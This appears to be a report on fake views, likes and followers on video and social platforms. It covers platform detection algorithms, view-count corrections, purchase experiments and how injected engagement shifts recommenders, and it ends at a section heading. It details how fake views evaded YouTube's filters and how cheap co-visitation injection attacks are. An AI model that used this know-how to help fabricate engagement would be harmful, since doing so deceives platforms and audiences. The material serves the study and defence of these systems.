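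TikTok's enforcement reports include fake likes and fake followers as well as fake accounts. Likes are closer than account numbers to what a recommender learns from, but readers can't calculate what share of likes TikTok removed without knowing the total number of likes. YouTube reports how many channels, videos and comments it removes, but not how many views. Ranking the three companies by these figures would mostly reflect differences in what they count and how early they block accounts.

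### Automated traffic

Estimates for the web as a whole are much higher. The security company Imperva estimated in its 2025 *Bad Bot Report* that 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024 was automated, and that 37 per cent came from what it calls bad bots. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, estimated that all bots made up about 31 per cent in the same year. Both companies sell protection against bots, and each measures traffic to its own customers, so neither has a random sample of the web.

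Even an exact figure for automated traffic would not measure fake engagement. Search engines use software to index pages, shops use it to check rivals' prices, and AI companies use it to collect text. A program that copies a YouTube video's title and description without starting the player generates traffic but not a view. Security companies also tend to count server requests, and one person opening one page can cause dozens.

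Some fake engagement, meanwhile, involves no automation: a click farm's paid workers count as human traffic in such a survey.

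## How platforms detect fake engagement

Traffic surveys such as Imperva's classify requests, the messages that a browser or app sends to a server. Platforms also start with the request because they can check it before recording the view. They then compare the account's activity with its past activity and with what other accounts were doing at the same time.

### Checks on one request

Every request carries an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, along with details of the software that sent it. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed describe how Cloudflare uses such details to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Website owners can block requests with suspicious scores, refuse addresses on a blocklist, or cap the number of requests from one address.

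A cap works badly when many people share an IP address. Internet providers that ran out of addresses now put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, usually without their knowledge. Bots sent 7 per cent of requests on the average shared address, compared with 13.1 per cent on other addresses. Cloudflare's customers nevertheless limited the shared addresses three times as often, probably because many users together easily exceed a cap meant for one person.

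These checks also miss a lot of fake engagement, because click farm workers' phones and hijacked phones in people's homes send ordinary requests. Cloudflare warns that new kinds of software don't behave as browsers used to. An AI agent that opens repair videos for its owner could fail a check, even if a well-disguised bot passes it.

### Checks on one account

An account that usually likes two pages a month is easy to catch when it likes 300 in an afternoon. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that Facebook limited how often an account could act and monitored accounts for abrupt changes in activity.

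Researchers also train classifiers on many features of an account or video at once. Dutta, Jobanputra and colleagues (2021) collected YouTube videos and channels from YouLikeHits, an exchange where people earn credits by liking and subscribing to one another's work. They trained models only on these examples, and the models flagged about 91 per cent of the exchange's videos and channels. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary videos the models would also flag, because a model that flagged everything would score 100 per cent.

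Account age is a weak sign of whether an account is fake. When Li and colleagues reviewed 36 fake commenters on YouTube, the accounts' ages varied widely. The most common age was six to 18 months, but the oldest account was more than six years old. Hijacked accounts are even harder to detect, because their history is genuine and a few extra likes barely change it.

### Lockstep behaviour and CopyCatch

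Facebook could not tell from a single Like whether it was genuine. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) therefore defined suspicious behaviour using only which accounts liked which pages, and when. Sellers of fake Likes reuse their accounts for many customers, who expect delivery by a deadline, so the accounts tend to like the same pages at around the same time.

CopyCatch classifies a group as suspicious if at least $n$ accounts liked the same $m$ pages and their Likes on each page fell within a period of length $2\Delta t$. Each page has its own period, so the accounts might like one page in January and the next in July. A looser version requires each account to match only a fraction $\rho$ of the pages. The basic algorithm alternates between adjusting the periods and swapping pages, and keeps a change only if the group then contains more suspicious Likes.

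Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Facebook keeps its real settings secret. A seller with 1,000 accounts can send all of them to four pages. If 20 of them then like a fifth page within a week, the group meets the definition, so the seller can safely deliver only 19 Likes a week to that page. Delivering 1,000 would take about a year.

A limit like this can hurt sellers even if it catches few accounts. At the 2026 prices, an Instagram account must serve at least five buyers to cover its verification cost, and under the illustrative settings it could serve only four in bulk. A seller might do better by giving each customer a different mix of accounts. Finding the best mix is a version of a mathematical problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved when the paper appeared.

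Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and traced all of them to deception. Only five involved fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from other malware, stolen passwords or tricks played on users. Most of the clusters therefore consisted of real people's accounts.

### LEAS

Li and colleagues built LEAS to find fake comments on YouTube. It searches near *seeds*, accounts that YouTube's other security checks have already identified as abusive. Many of the comments were as short as "cool" or "oh", so the wording gave little away, and LEAS ignores it. It works as follows:

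1. Link any two accounts that commented on the same video in the past 30 days. The weight of the link is the number of videos they have in common, and LEAS drops links below a minimum weight.
2. Take one seed and collect the accounts linked to it, then the accounts linked to those, until the sample is several times larger than the expected cluster. Leave out accounts with more than 500 links, since few known spammers have that many.
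3. Give the seed a score of 1 and let the scores spread along the links for a few steps. Accounts with many short routes back to the seed receive the highest scores.
4. Sort the accounts by score and cut the list where the accounts above the cut are best separated from the rest.

For the third step, let $A$ be the matrix of links in the sample and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each account's number of links. LEAS repeatedly multiplies the starting scores by

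$$\bar{A} = D^{-1/2}(A + I)D^{-1/2}$$

and from the results builds a small matrix $V$, whose columns describe the neighbourhood of the seed $s$. It then finds the list of scores $y$ that solves

$$\min \lVert y \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y = Vz,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y_s \ge 1$$

The scores must be a mixture of the columns of $V$, so LEAS generally cannot give the seed a score of 1 and every other account 0. Minimising the total score keeps the scores concentrated on accounts close to the seed.

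The fourth step uses *conductance*, the number of links that leave a group divided by the sum of its members' links. Suppose 20 accounts all link to one another and have ten links to outsiders in total. Each member has 19 links within the group, so the members' links sum to 20 × 19 + 10 = 390, and the conductance is 10/390, or 2.6 per cent. The next account on the list is an ordinary commenter who links to five of the 20 and to 40 other people. Adding this account raises the conductance to 45/435, or 10.3 per cent, so LEAS ends the group at the twentieth account.

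On data from 3 August 2015, LEAS started with 955 seeds and found about 24,000 accounts. It reached 8,500 of them from more than one seed, and reviewers judged all 36 that they sampled from this group to be fake. It reached each of the other 15,500 from a single seed, and reviewers judged 98 of the 100 that they sampled to be fake. Li and colleagues report this second result as 98 per cent accuracy. However, the reviewers drew those 100 only from clusters in which more than 70 per cent of the possible links existed, so the figure doesn't cover looser clusters. It also doesn't measure how many fake commenters LEAS missed.

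Li and colleagues found that LEAS was ten times faster than CopyCatch on average and used fewer machines. However, they took CopyCatch's times from the Facebook paper, whose tests used up to 10.4 billion Likes, while the YouTube graph had tens of millions of links. Part of the difference in speed may therefore come from the data.

### SynchroTrap and FRAUDAR

CopyCatch suits page Likes because a user can like a page only once. People can play a song or upload photos repeatedly, so Cao and colleagues designed SynchroTrap to cover repeatable actions on Facebook and Instagram. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same target, or come from the same IP address, within a period such as an hour. SynchroTrap divides the number of matches by the two accounts' total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. If each account liked ten pages and eight Likes matched, their similarity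 would be 8/12, or about 0.67. It then links similar pairs into clusters.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found more than 2 million accounts. For each type of activity, reviewers judged at least 99 per cent of the sampled accounts to be malicious. Facebook acted only on large clusters because almost all the accounts in clusters of more than 200 proved malicious. If the sample was representative, up to about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts flagged for page Likes could still have been innocent.

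Sellers can try to hide a group by having its accounts also follow celebrities or like popular pages. This *camouflage* can weaken LEAS, since links to ordinary users raise a group's conductance. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) introduced FRAUDAR, which was designed to resist it. In its simplest form, FRAUDAR calculates a density by counting the follows from a set of accounts to a set of customers and dividing by the total number of accounts and customers. If 100 bots all follow 50 customers, the density is 5,000/150, or 33.3. The bots can each follow a thousand celebrities without lowering this density, because those follows lie outside the group.

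FRAUDAR starts with all accounts and customers and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the remaining group densest. It then returns the densest group it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group is at least half as dense as the densest possible group. So if the densest fraudulent group is more than twice as dense as any honest one, the group FRAUDAR returns will contain at least one fraudulent member. The guarantee does not cover fraud that is less dense than genuine communities.

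On a 2009 copy of Twitter's follower graph, FRAUDAR found a group of more than 4,000 followers and more than 4,000 accounts they followed, in which 68 per cent of the possible follows existed. Reviewers who didn't know which accounts it had flagged judged 57 per cent of a sample of the followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of unflagged accounts with similar follower counts. The comparison makes the result easier to interpret, because the 57 per cent alone could look high if reviewers were quick to call any odd account fake. But some of the 25 per cent may have been fakes that FRAUDAR missed.

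### When most removed views are real

Suppose a platform records 1 million views, of which 1 per cent are fake. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the fake views and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones.

| | Fake views | Real views |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Left | 1,000 | 980,100 |

More than half of the removed views are real, because the detector had 99 times as many real views as fake ones to judge. If the same detector were tested on equal numbers of fake and real views, about 99 per cent of the views it removed would be fake. Researchers who test on such data will therefore overestimate how well detectors work on a platform where fakes are rare.

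Whether this detector is good enough depends on how the platform uses its results. It may be good enough for training a recommender, because removing the flagged views cuts the fake share from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent and keeps 99 per cent of the real views. If the platform also punished the account behind each removed view, it could punish more real people than bots. To make 99 per cent of removed views fake while still catching 90 per cent of the fakes, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real view in 11,000.

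Platforms have good reason to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Many real viewers have odd habits, so judging accounts one at a time causes many mistakes, but hundreds of people rarely make the same series of odd choices at the same times. Platforms can also match the penalty to their confidence. When LEAS flagged an account, YouTube removed that day's fake engagement, but it closed accounts only when it was very confident that they were repeat offenders.

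Recent disclosures seldom include error rates. ITWeb reports that TikTok removed more than 143.8 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report* says it acted on 86 million in the following quarter. Neither report gives the number of real users TikTok mistook for fakes. The streaming service Twitch improved its detection of fake viewers in July 2025 but introduced the changes slowly. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said the company wanted to avoid filtering out real users, according to PPC Land's *Twitch viewbot crackdown exposes massive artificial audience inflation*.

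### Whose behaviour disappears

The 9,900 lost real views do little harm to a recommender if they are a random sample. But if they all come from a group of users who make 5 per cent of the real views, that group loses a fifth of its 49,500 views, even though the detector's average error rate is still 1 per cent. The recommender then has less evidence of what the group likes, and videos popular with its members look less popular than they are.

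People on shared IP addresses could be such a group. Giotsas and Fayed found that address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so a recommender trained on traffic filtered by address could lose more evidence about viewers there. The bot scores did not have this bias in Cloudflare's evaluation, since the median share of requests they classified as bot traffic was almost the same for shared and other addresses. The problem came from the website owners' caps, and owners could reduce it by setting higher caps for addresses they know many people share.

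Group detection risks flagging people who act together for innocent reasons. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) searched for coordinated accounts on TikTok around the European Parliament elections in Germany and found that the largest networks came from similarities that TikTok itself encourages. Fans who all play a new single within an hour of its release could look much like a seller's accounts, especially if they did the same for the last five singles.

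Measures against fake engagement can also affect the genuine activity of people whose accounts were hijacked. When CopyCatch caught an account, Facebook removed some of its Likes from the past month and blocked it from liking pages for the next month. Someone with a malicious browser extension would therefore have been unable to like pages during that time. SynchroTrap's approach is better for these users because Facebook cancelled an action only if it matched an action by every other account in the cluster, which left most of the owner's own activity in place.

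### What weakens detection

Paid workers and hijacked accounts mainly get past checks on requests and account histories, because the devices and much of the behaviour are genuine. They can still act in lockstep when a seller sends them all to the same customers. But *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015) cites a study of reputation sellers on the Chinese platform Weibo, in which simple changes in the workers' behaviour severely reduced detectors' accuracy.

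Slow and scattered activity weakens group detection. Every detector needs thresholds, and *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) points out that attacks below them escape. CopyCatch also misses groups whose members' activity overlaps only partly, according to *The Art of Social Bots* (2019). *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) found that some sellers of Likes escaped group detection by having their accounts avoid acting in lockstep and like seemingly random pages. A classifier that used the content and other features of the accounts' timelines still caught them with high accuracy, so a platform benefits from combining different kinds of detector.

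Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from a seller with unlimited accounts. If the detection period contains $w$ matching periods, they prove that fewer than

$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}$$

accounts can act on one target without detection. With their example settings of one-hour periods and a week of data, $w$ is 168 and the limit is about $2 \times 10^{49}$ accounts. The true limit may be far lower, but this proof gives a seller no practical reason to worry.

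Their economic argument is more convincing. Spreading out the work requires more accounts or more time, and customers who paid for delivery this week won't wait a year. The argument applies less well to someone like Michael Smith, whose bots played his own songs, because he had no customers to satisfy.

Language models weaken detection methods that depend on text. One of Dutta and colleagues' models measures how similar a video's comments are, and a seller can now give every account a different plausible comment. But varying the comments doesn't change which accounts commented on which videos, so LEAS would draw the same links between accounts. If software also invented a varied viewing history for each account, checks on individual accounts would be less reliable. If it varied the accounts' targets and timing too, groups would be harder to find.

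Clancy wrote in May 2026 that companies selling fake viewers quickly adapt to each update of Twitch's detectors (Engadget, *Twitch has new penalties for streamers caught viewbotting, CEO says*, 2026). Twitch now also penalises streamers by temporarily capping the number of simultaneous viewers it displays for channels that persistently use bots. It bases the cap on the channel's past genuine audience and withholds some details of enforcement to make the cap harder to get around. Some users fear that people will send bots to a rival's channel to have it capped. The cap could also hide real growth in a channel's audience.

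### The bias in known fakes

Companies often train detectors on fakes they have already caught, which are mostly the easy ones, so the training data can leave out many others. When Facebook tried a different kind of detector, called SynchroTrap, it caught 730,000 accounts for page Likes. Facebook's other methods had missed 555,000 of them.

Suppose Facebook had trained a classifier on the 175,000 known accounts, and it recognised 95 per cent of accounts like them but only 10 per cent of the others. A test on known fakes would show a detection rate of 95 per cent. Across all 730,000 accounts, the rate would be about 30 per cent, and that figure excludes any fakes that SynchroTrap also missed.

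The examples of real behaviour have a similar problem, because engineers usually have to treat unflagged accounts as real. Some of these accounts are undetected fakes, and training on them leads the classifier to treat their behaviour as normal. Sellers could exploit this, because the Weibo study also found that tampering with the training data could severely damage detectors.

LEAS inherits some of this bias through its seeds. It can find accounts that other checks missed, but only if they commented on enough of the same videos as an account that those checks caught. It couldn't find a separate network of fake commenters if none of them were already known. CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes, so it doesn't need known fakes, though its definition still limits what it can find.

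Dutta and colleagues collected examples directly from an exchange instead of relying on YouTube's detections, but all of the examples came from one service. A platform could buy engagement for its own test videos from many sellers, which would give it confirmed fakes that weren't selected by its existing detectors. The sample would still not include fakes from operators like Smith, who don't sell to the public.

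## How view counts are corrected, and what correction misses

In December 2012, YouTube cut more than 2 billion views from the channels of three record companies in a single day. This is probably the most famous case of view-count correction, in which a platform removes views it judges illegitimate. However, most of those views seem to have been genuine.

### The 2012 removal

Hoffberger reports in *YouTube strips Universal and Sony of 2 billion fake views* that Universal's channel lost more than 1 billion of its 7 billion views, Sony's lost over 850 million and RCA's lost 159 million. There was some reason to suspect fraud, since YouTube was taking down other users' videos that week for automated view inflation, and sellers of views were complaining online that their customers had been caught. But Universal replied that its channel had been mostly dormant since the company moved its music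 to Vevo, a video service it owned jointly with Sony and others.

The trade magazine *Billboard* then published YouTube's explanation, which Techdirt's *No, The Major Labels Didn't Fake 2 Billion YouTube Views* (2012) quotes. YouTube had stopped counting views of "dead videos", which were no longer on a channel, and the labels had moved thousands of videos to Vevo over three years. YouTube had removed only about 1.5 million of Sony's and Universal's views as spam, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. A blog post, *Billboard has found the missing views... mostly* (2013), objected that 1.5 million was still a lot for reputable companies. It also quotes a figure of 1.3 billion spam views for all of YouTube.

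A month later, Lady Gaga's Vevo channel lost about 7 per cent of its views, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTube strips Lady Gaga of 156 million views in new scandal*. The labels' videos had been moved to Vevo, so the move could not explain this loss. YouTube did not comment, and the missing views could have been spam or belonged to videos that Vevo had since deleted. The reporter had also bought 60,000 views for $60, and they were still on YouTube's counter.

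Researchers have nevertheless cited the figure of 2 billion. Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, cite it as a report of suspected fraudulent views, and Castaldo and colleagues cite it as an example of YouTube enforcing its policy. A drop in a view count shows that the platform removed views, but not why.

In February 2014 YouTube announced that it would periodically audit old views. Until then it had checked views for spam immediately after they occurred, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now periodically audit video views* (2014). The 2012 removals show, however, that it had sometimes revisited old counts.

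### Fake views sent to five video sites

To measure how many fake views video sites missed, Marciel and colleagues sent fake views to their own videos. Their program opened a video's page and played the video. They used random strings as titles so that nobody else would find the videos, and in a check, 209 such videos attracted only 21 outside views in three months. Because they knew how many fake views they had sent, they could calculate the share that each site counted.

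In one test, the program played a video 100, 400 or 500 times a day from one IP address for eight days. This should have been easy to catch, because in records of millions of YouTube sessions from a residential internet provider, no address had played the same video more than 100 times in a day. YouTube counted none of the fake views. Dailymotion counted almost all of them at the lowest rate and 85 per cent at the highest. Vimeo and two smaller sites, Myvideo.de and TV UOL, counted more than 95 per cent at all three rates.

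More careful behaviour got past YouTube too:

- YouTube counted every view up to eight a day from one address to one video. Above that the share fell quickly, reaching zero beyond 30 a day.
- When the researchers spread the views over 10, 20 or 40 addresses, each playing the video three times a day, YouTube counted more than 73 per cent.
- On a network that about 100 people shared, YouTube typically counted 60 per cent of the fake views on working days but almost none on days off, when there was little other traffic to hide them.
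- YouTube took 12 days to start discounting views from an address it had never seen before, compared with one day for an address it already knew.

YouTube's filter could also discount harmless views. The researchers ran one program that played a video once a day, and later started another at the same address that played a different video 30 times a day. YouTube stopped counting the first program's views a day after the second program started, and resumed counting them two days after the second program stopped. A person's views could have gone uncounted in the same way if they shared an address with a bot.

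Marciel and colleagues recruited viewers to measure how often the sites rejected views by real people. YouTube counted 322 of 330 views by volunteers from social media, and 537 of 599 by workers hired through a crowdsourcing site. The researchers treated all of these viewers as genuine, so they classed the 62 uncounted paid views as errors. But under the definition used here, watching a video only for a fee is fake engagement, so YouTube was right to reject those 62 views and should also have rejected the other 537, or 90 per cent of the paid views.

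YouTube filtered fake views less strictly from its count of monetised views, those that came with an advertisement, than from its public count. Marciel and colleagues sent 20 views a day to each test video for 20 days and counted only those in which the program had watched a whole ad and the whole video. YouTube included 7 per cent of these fake views in the public count and 82 per cent in the monetised one, which it shows separately to uploaders. The paper describes the monetised counter as accepting at least 75 per cent more fake views, but the difference is 75 percentage points, or almost 12 times as many views. Dailymotion was stricter with monetised views, counting 72 per cent of the fake ones, compared with 97 per cent in its public count.

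The researchers then bought ads to run on their own videos, which let them see both sides of the transaction. On two videos, YouTube charged them €5.65 for 91 ad views by the program but added only 25 views to the public counters. More than eight months later, it had refunded none of the money. On two other videos, YouTube noticed the fraud within days, suspended the uploader's advertising account and refunded €4.85.

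These tests are more than a decade old, so they are a poor guide to how well the sites filter views today. YouTube accepted the results as valid at the time, and they remain useful evidence that a company can recognise a playback as fake for one purpose and still count it for another.

### Corrections on French news channels

Castaldo and colleagues studied corrections to the view counts of other people's videos, without knowing which views were fake. From January 2021 to May 2022, they tracked 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels, recording each video's view count every hour for its first week.

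YouTube doesn't publish its corrections, so the researchers had to infer them from drops in the view count between hourly checks. If a video gains 400 real views in an hour and YouTube removes 500 fake ones, the count falls by 100 and the correction is visible. If YouTube removes only 250, the count rises by 150 and looks normal. To find out how many corrections they were missing, the researchers also checked 1,012 videos every five minutes, about as often as YouTube updated the counts. Hourly checks missed 66 per cent of the corrections visible in the five-minute data.

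They therefore trained a classifier to recognise hours that contained a hidden correction. It used the changes in the count over the 12 hours before and after, the time of day and the video's age. For each hour $h$ that contained a correction, they estimated its size as

$$\hat{c}_h = \min(v_{h-1}, v_{h+1}) - v_h$$

where $v_h$ is the change in the count during that hour. Suppose the count rose by 400 in the hour before, 150 in the hour itself and 450 in the hour after. If the classifier flags the middle hour, the estimate is 400 − 150 = 250 removed views.

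With this method, Castaldo and colleagues found corrections on 61 per cent of the videos and 90 per cent of the channels. The corrections came to about 22.5 million views, or 0.5 per cent of the total. That is probably too low, because on the five-minute data the method missed 36 per cent of the corrections and added only about 5 per cent that had not happened. If it performed equally well on the full data, the true figure would be about 0.7 per cent. Even that figure would exclude any views that YouTube removed after the first week and any fake views that YouTube never caught.

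Corrections also varied widely around the average. More than 80 per cent of them fell on 20 per cent of the videos. Among the 20 most viewed channels, mostly traditional media, corrections were between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent of real views. On some smaller channels they reached 40 per cent.

#### When the corrections came

YouTube removed most of the views in batches. In a typical hour it removed a few dozen views across all the videos, but between 4 and 6 p.m. it removed thousands, with a peak of more than 10,000 at 5 p.m. Real viewing instead peaked in the evening and at night. The researchers concluded that YouTube made most corrections once a day.

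Only about 10 per cent of the corrections came before a video had received 80 per cent of its real views, and 54 per cent came after it had stopped receiving them. These shares refer to the first week, when news videos usually receive most of their views. Fake views that stay on the counter during a video's busiest hours can make it look popular when that matters most.

The data record when YouTube removed the fake views, not when they arrived. If someone bought views on a video's fifth day and YouTube removed them on the sixth, the correction would count as late even though it took only a day. The study therefore shows that corrections came late in a video's life, but it can't measure the delay between a fake view and its removal.

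#### Do fake views bring real ones?

Channels with more real views also had more corrections. When Castaldo and colleagues plotted the two on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 1.06, so corrections rose slightly more than in proportion to real views. On that line, a channel with ten times as many real views has about 11.5 times as many corrections.

The researchers were concerned that fake views might have attracted real ones by making videos look popular. They could not test this because they didn't know whether the fake or real views came first. They also saw no apparent reason why popular videos should attract more fake views, but bots may play popular videos to make their histories look normal, as fake followers do by following celebrities. A filter that wrongly removes a fixed share of real views would also produce a slope of about 1, even if nobody had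 bought any views.

### Purchases on seven platforms

Buying fake engagement solves the problem of timing, because the buyer knows when the order went in. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has repeated such an experiment since 2019. For the latest round, which the centre published in January 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues created 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. They then spent €252 with ten sellers and received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 accounts, at roughly a quarter of a cent each. (Their report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with paid advertisements.)

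| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2025 | Same, 2024 | Same, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% | 74% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% | 97% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% | – |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | – | – |

The centre's report puts the share of the engagement that remained on TikTok at 83.13 per cent in its text and 68.13 per cent in its table. One figure is presumably a typing error, but either would be an improvement on 2024, when almost all of it remained.

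Platforms have become better at removing what these sellers deliver. On average, they removed 50 per cent of the accounts in 2025, compared with 13 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2021. On YouTube, the share of engagement that survived has fallen in every round since 2020. But on every platform except X, most of the engagement remained after four weeks.

Closing an account and removing its engagement are separate actions. VKontakte, a Russian social network, closed almost all the accounts but left up their likes and other activity. Bluesky closed more than half and removed none of the engagement. TikTok closed very few accounts but removed at least a sixth of the engagement. Closing an account prevents it from producing more fake likes, but a model could still learn from the old ones if the platform keeps them in its records.

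The researchers also reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms. No platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5 per cent. X's figure may be low partly because it had probably already removed the accounts that were easiest to identify. TikTok's response is harder to excuse, because when the researchers sent it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but left similar activity on the others.

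Sellers delivered more slowly in 2025, completing about 76.5 per cent of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent a year earlier. The centre treats slow delivery as a sign of better detection. That may be right, but sellers also advertise gradual delivery because it looks more natural.

The experiment's removal rates are hard to apply more widely. They combine views with likes, comments and shares, so they aren't rates for views alone. Some sellers replace engagement that disappears, so a platform may have removed more than the final count suggests. But almost all the activity on these posts was fake, which should make bought engagement easier to spot here than on a popular video. A platform that misses half of it on these posts might miss more on popular videos.

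### Why correcting a counter need not correct a model

If a platform subtracts 1,000 fake views from a counter, the counter shows what it would have shown without them. But if a model has already trained on those views, deleting the records does not undo what it learned from them.

Suppose a model keeps one number for each video, $s$, its estimate of the chance that a viewer will watch to the end. After each view it updates the estimate by

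$$s \leftarrow s + 0.1\,(y - s)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the viewer finished the video and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 0.20 when a bot plays the video to the end, which raises it to 0.28. Two real viewers then leave early, and it falls to about 0.23. Without the bot it would have been 0.16. If an engineer now deletes the bot's view from the log, the counter is right but the estimate is still 0.23.

New data gradually reduce the error. In this example, each real view shrinks it by a tenth, so after 20 real views it falls from 0.08 to less than 0.01. An engineer could also calculate the remaining error and subtract it, but this is much harder in a large recommender, where one view changes many numbers at once and every later change depends on the values left by earlier views. The reliable remedy is to take a copy of the model saved before the fake views and retrain it on the cleaned records. This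 takes time and computing power, and it removes only the fake views that the platform has found by then.

Even full retraining can leave an indirect effect of fake views. Suppose the fake views led the recommender to show the video to 50,000 extra people, and 5,000 of them watched it. Those 5,000 views are genuine, so no detector should remove them, and the new model will train on them. The platform would have no comparable data on the videos those people would otherwise have seen.

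The timing of corrections matters more for a recommender than for a counter. Castaldo and colleagues found that three-quarters of the videos on YouTube's trending page were less than a day old. They cite research in which two-thirds of the suggestions beside a given video lasted less than two days. If YouTube had cleaned its training data on the same schedule as its public counter, its models could have trained on many fake views before the daily correction removed them.

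YouTube may well filter its training data separately from its public view counts, and could do so sooner or more strictly. Experiments by Marciel and colleagues show that it once applied very different filters to two counts of the same playbacks. The public count was the cleaner of those two, but the training data could equally be cleaner than the public count.

### Changing what the counter shows

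A platform can also change its definition of a view or stop showing the number. According to PPC Land, on 31 March 2025 YouTube began counting a view of a Short, its short vertical video format, as soon as playback starts. It extended the rule to all formats in August 2026. Weinstein (2026) objected in *Want inflated YouTube view counts?* that ignoring very short views had helped keep bots and people who never engaged with the video out of the count.

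This criticism of the public counter is fair, because a bot can now add a view by playing a single frame. That takes less time than the old standard required, so the cheapest views should become even cheaper. But YouTube did not change its recommendations or the basis of creators' pay, so someone who buys these views will get a higher count and perhaps little else.

The new definition also makes corrections harder to study. If a video gains 400 views in an hour under the old definition while YouTube removes 500, its count falls by 100, and an observer can see that views were removed. If the new definition raises the hourly gain to 700, the count rises by 200 and the same correction is hidden. Researchers who repeat the French study will have to retrain their classifier, and they can't directly compare counts from before and after the change.

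Twitch's cap on displayed viewers does not require Twitch to decide which viewers are fake. The cap makes buying viewers less useful for raising the displayed count, but it does not by itself remove the bots' activity from Twitch's records.

The Chinese video service iQIYI went further in 2018 and replaced its public view counts with a popularity score. Hiding the count removes one reason to buy views, but buyers could still try to raise the score or influence recommendations. Outside researchers can also no longer look for sudden drops in the count.

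## How fabricated signals change what a recommender learns

When a platform fails to remove a fake view, the effect on its recommendations depends on how the recommender works. In a popularity ranking, the view adds one to a total. In other systems, it can change which videos the model scores as similar or predicts people will watch next. Researchers use the terms *shilling* and *injection attack* for adding fake accounts or activity to change a recommender's output. Most attackers want to promote one item, but some want to lower a rival item's ranking or make the whole service worse.

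### Popularity ranking

The simplest recommender shows everyone the same list of the most watched items. It gives item $i$ the score $s_i = n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of views the item received over a period such as the past day. Each fake view raises the score by one, so an attacker has to buy enough views to match the score of the lowest item on the list.

Suppose the tenth video on a trending page has 5,000 views and the target video has 200. The attacker needs 4,801 fake views to overtake it, which cost about $32 at the 2026 retail price for fake YouTube views if the platform counts them all. If the tenth video has 500,000 views, the cost is about $3,350. Reaching a larger audience therefore costs more, and anyone looking at the page can see that an unknown video has appeared.

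A place on the list also brings real views, which count towards the next day's ranking. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) argues that linking visibility and evaluation in this way may amplify manipulation. It cites work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian showing that a single malicious bot can influence a group's outcome indirectly, through a recommender.

*CoSimRec* (2026) simulated such feedback loops with news, film and music data. Coordinated content gained exposure in all three, although neither the ranker nor the simulated users had information about which items were risky. Giving the ranker that information reduced the exposure. However, the simulated users are only a rough substitute for real ones. In one version, they followed a model fitted to real news clicks. Given one article that a reader had clicked and one they had not, this model rated the clicked one higher only 59 per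 cent of the time.

### Co-visitation

Lists headed "people who viewed this also viewed" can come from *co-visitation*, a count of how often people view two items in the same session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, write the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of shared views, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the items' total views. The simplest choice is $f = 1$, which ranks items by the raw number of shared views. Amazon's published method amounts to dividing by $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$, and YouTube's divided by $w_i w_j$.

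Suppose video A has 100,000 views. The tenth video on A's recommendation list has 10,000 views, 400 of them shared with A. The target, which an attacker wants to promote, has 200 views, 30 of them shared with A. Each time the attacker's program plays A and then the target, it adds one to their shared views and one to each video's total. If the recommender ranks videos by raw shared views, the target needs 401 to pass the tenth video, which takes 371 fake sessions.

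Under the square-root formula, A's views affect both scores equally and cancel out. The tenth video's score is then proportional to $400/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 4$, and after $m$ fake sessions the target's is proportional to

$$\frac{30 + m}{\sqrt{200 + m}}$$

This is 3.96 after 30 sessions and 4.01 after 31, so 31 sessions are enough.

Dividing by popularity is useful because raw counts would fill every list with hits. The target shares 15 per cent of its views with A, compared with 4 per cent for the tenth video, so it may well suit A's audience better. But the formula cannot distinguish real shared views from fake ones, so normalising to help small videos also makes them cheaper to promote, by a factor of twelve in this example.

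YouTube's published formula favours small videos even more. It gives the target 30/200, or 0.15, and the tenth video 400/10,000, or 0.04, so the target is ahead without any fake views. YouTube therefore excluded videos below a minimum number of views. If the minimum is 1,000, the target needs 800 more views, but only 11 must come from sessions with A. Those 11 raise its score to 41/1,000, just above the tenth video's, and the other 789 can be ordinary bought views. A shop would charge about $5 for 800 views. A higher minimum would raise the attacker's costs but also keep more genuine new videos off the lists.

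#### Tests on real websites

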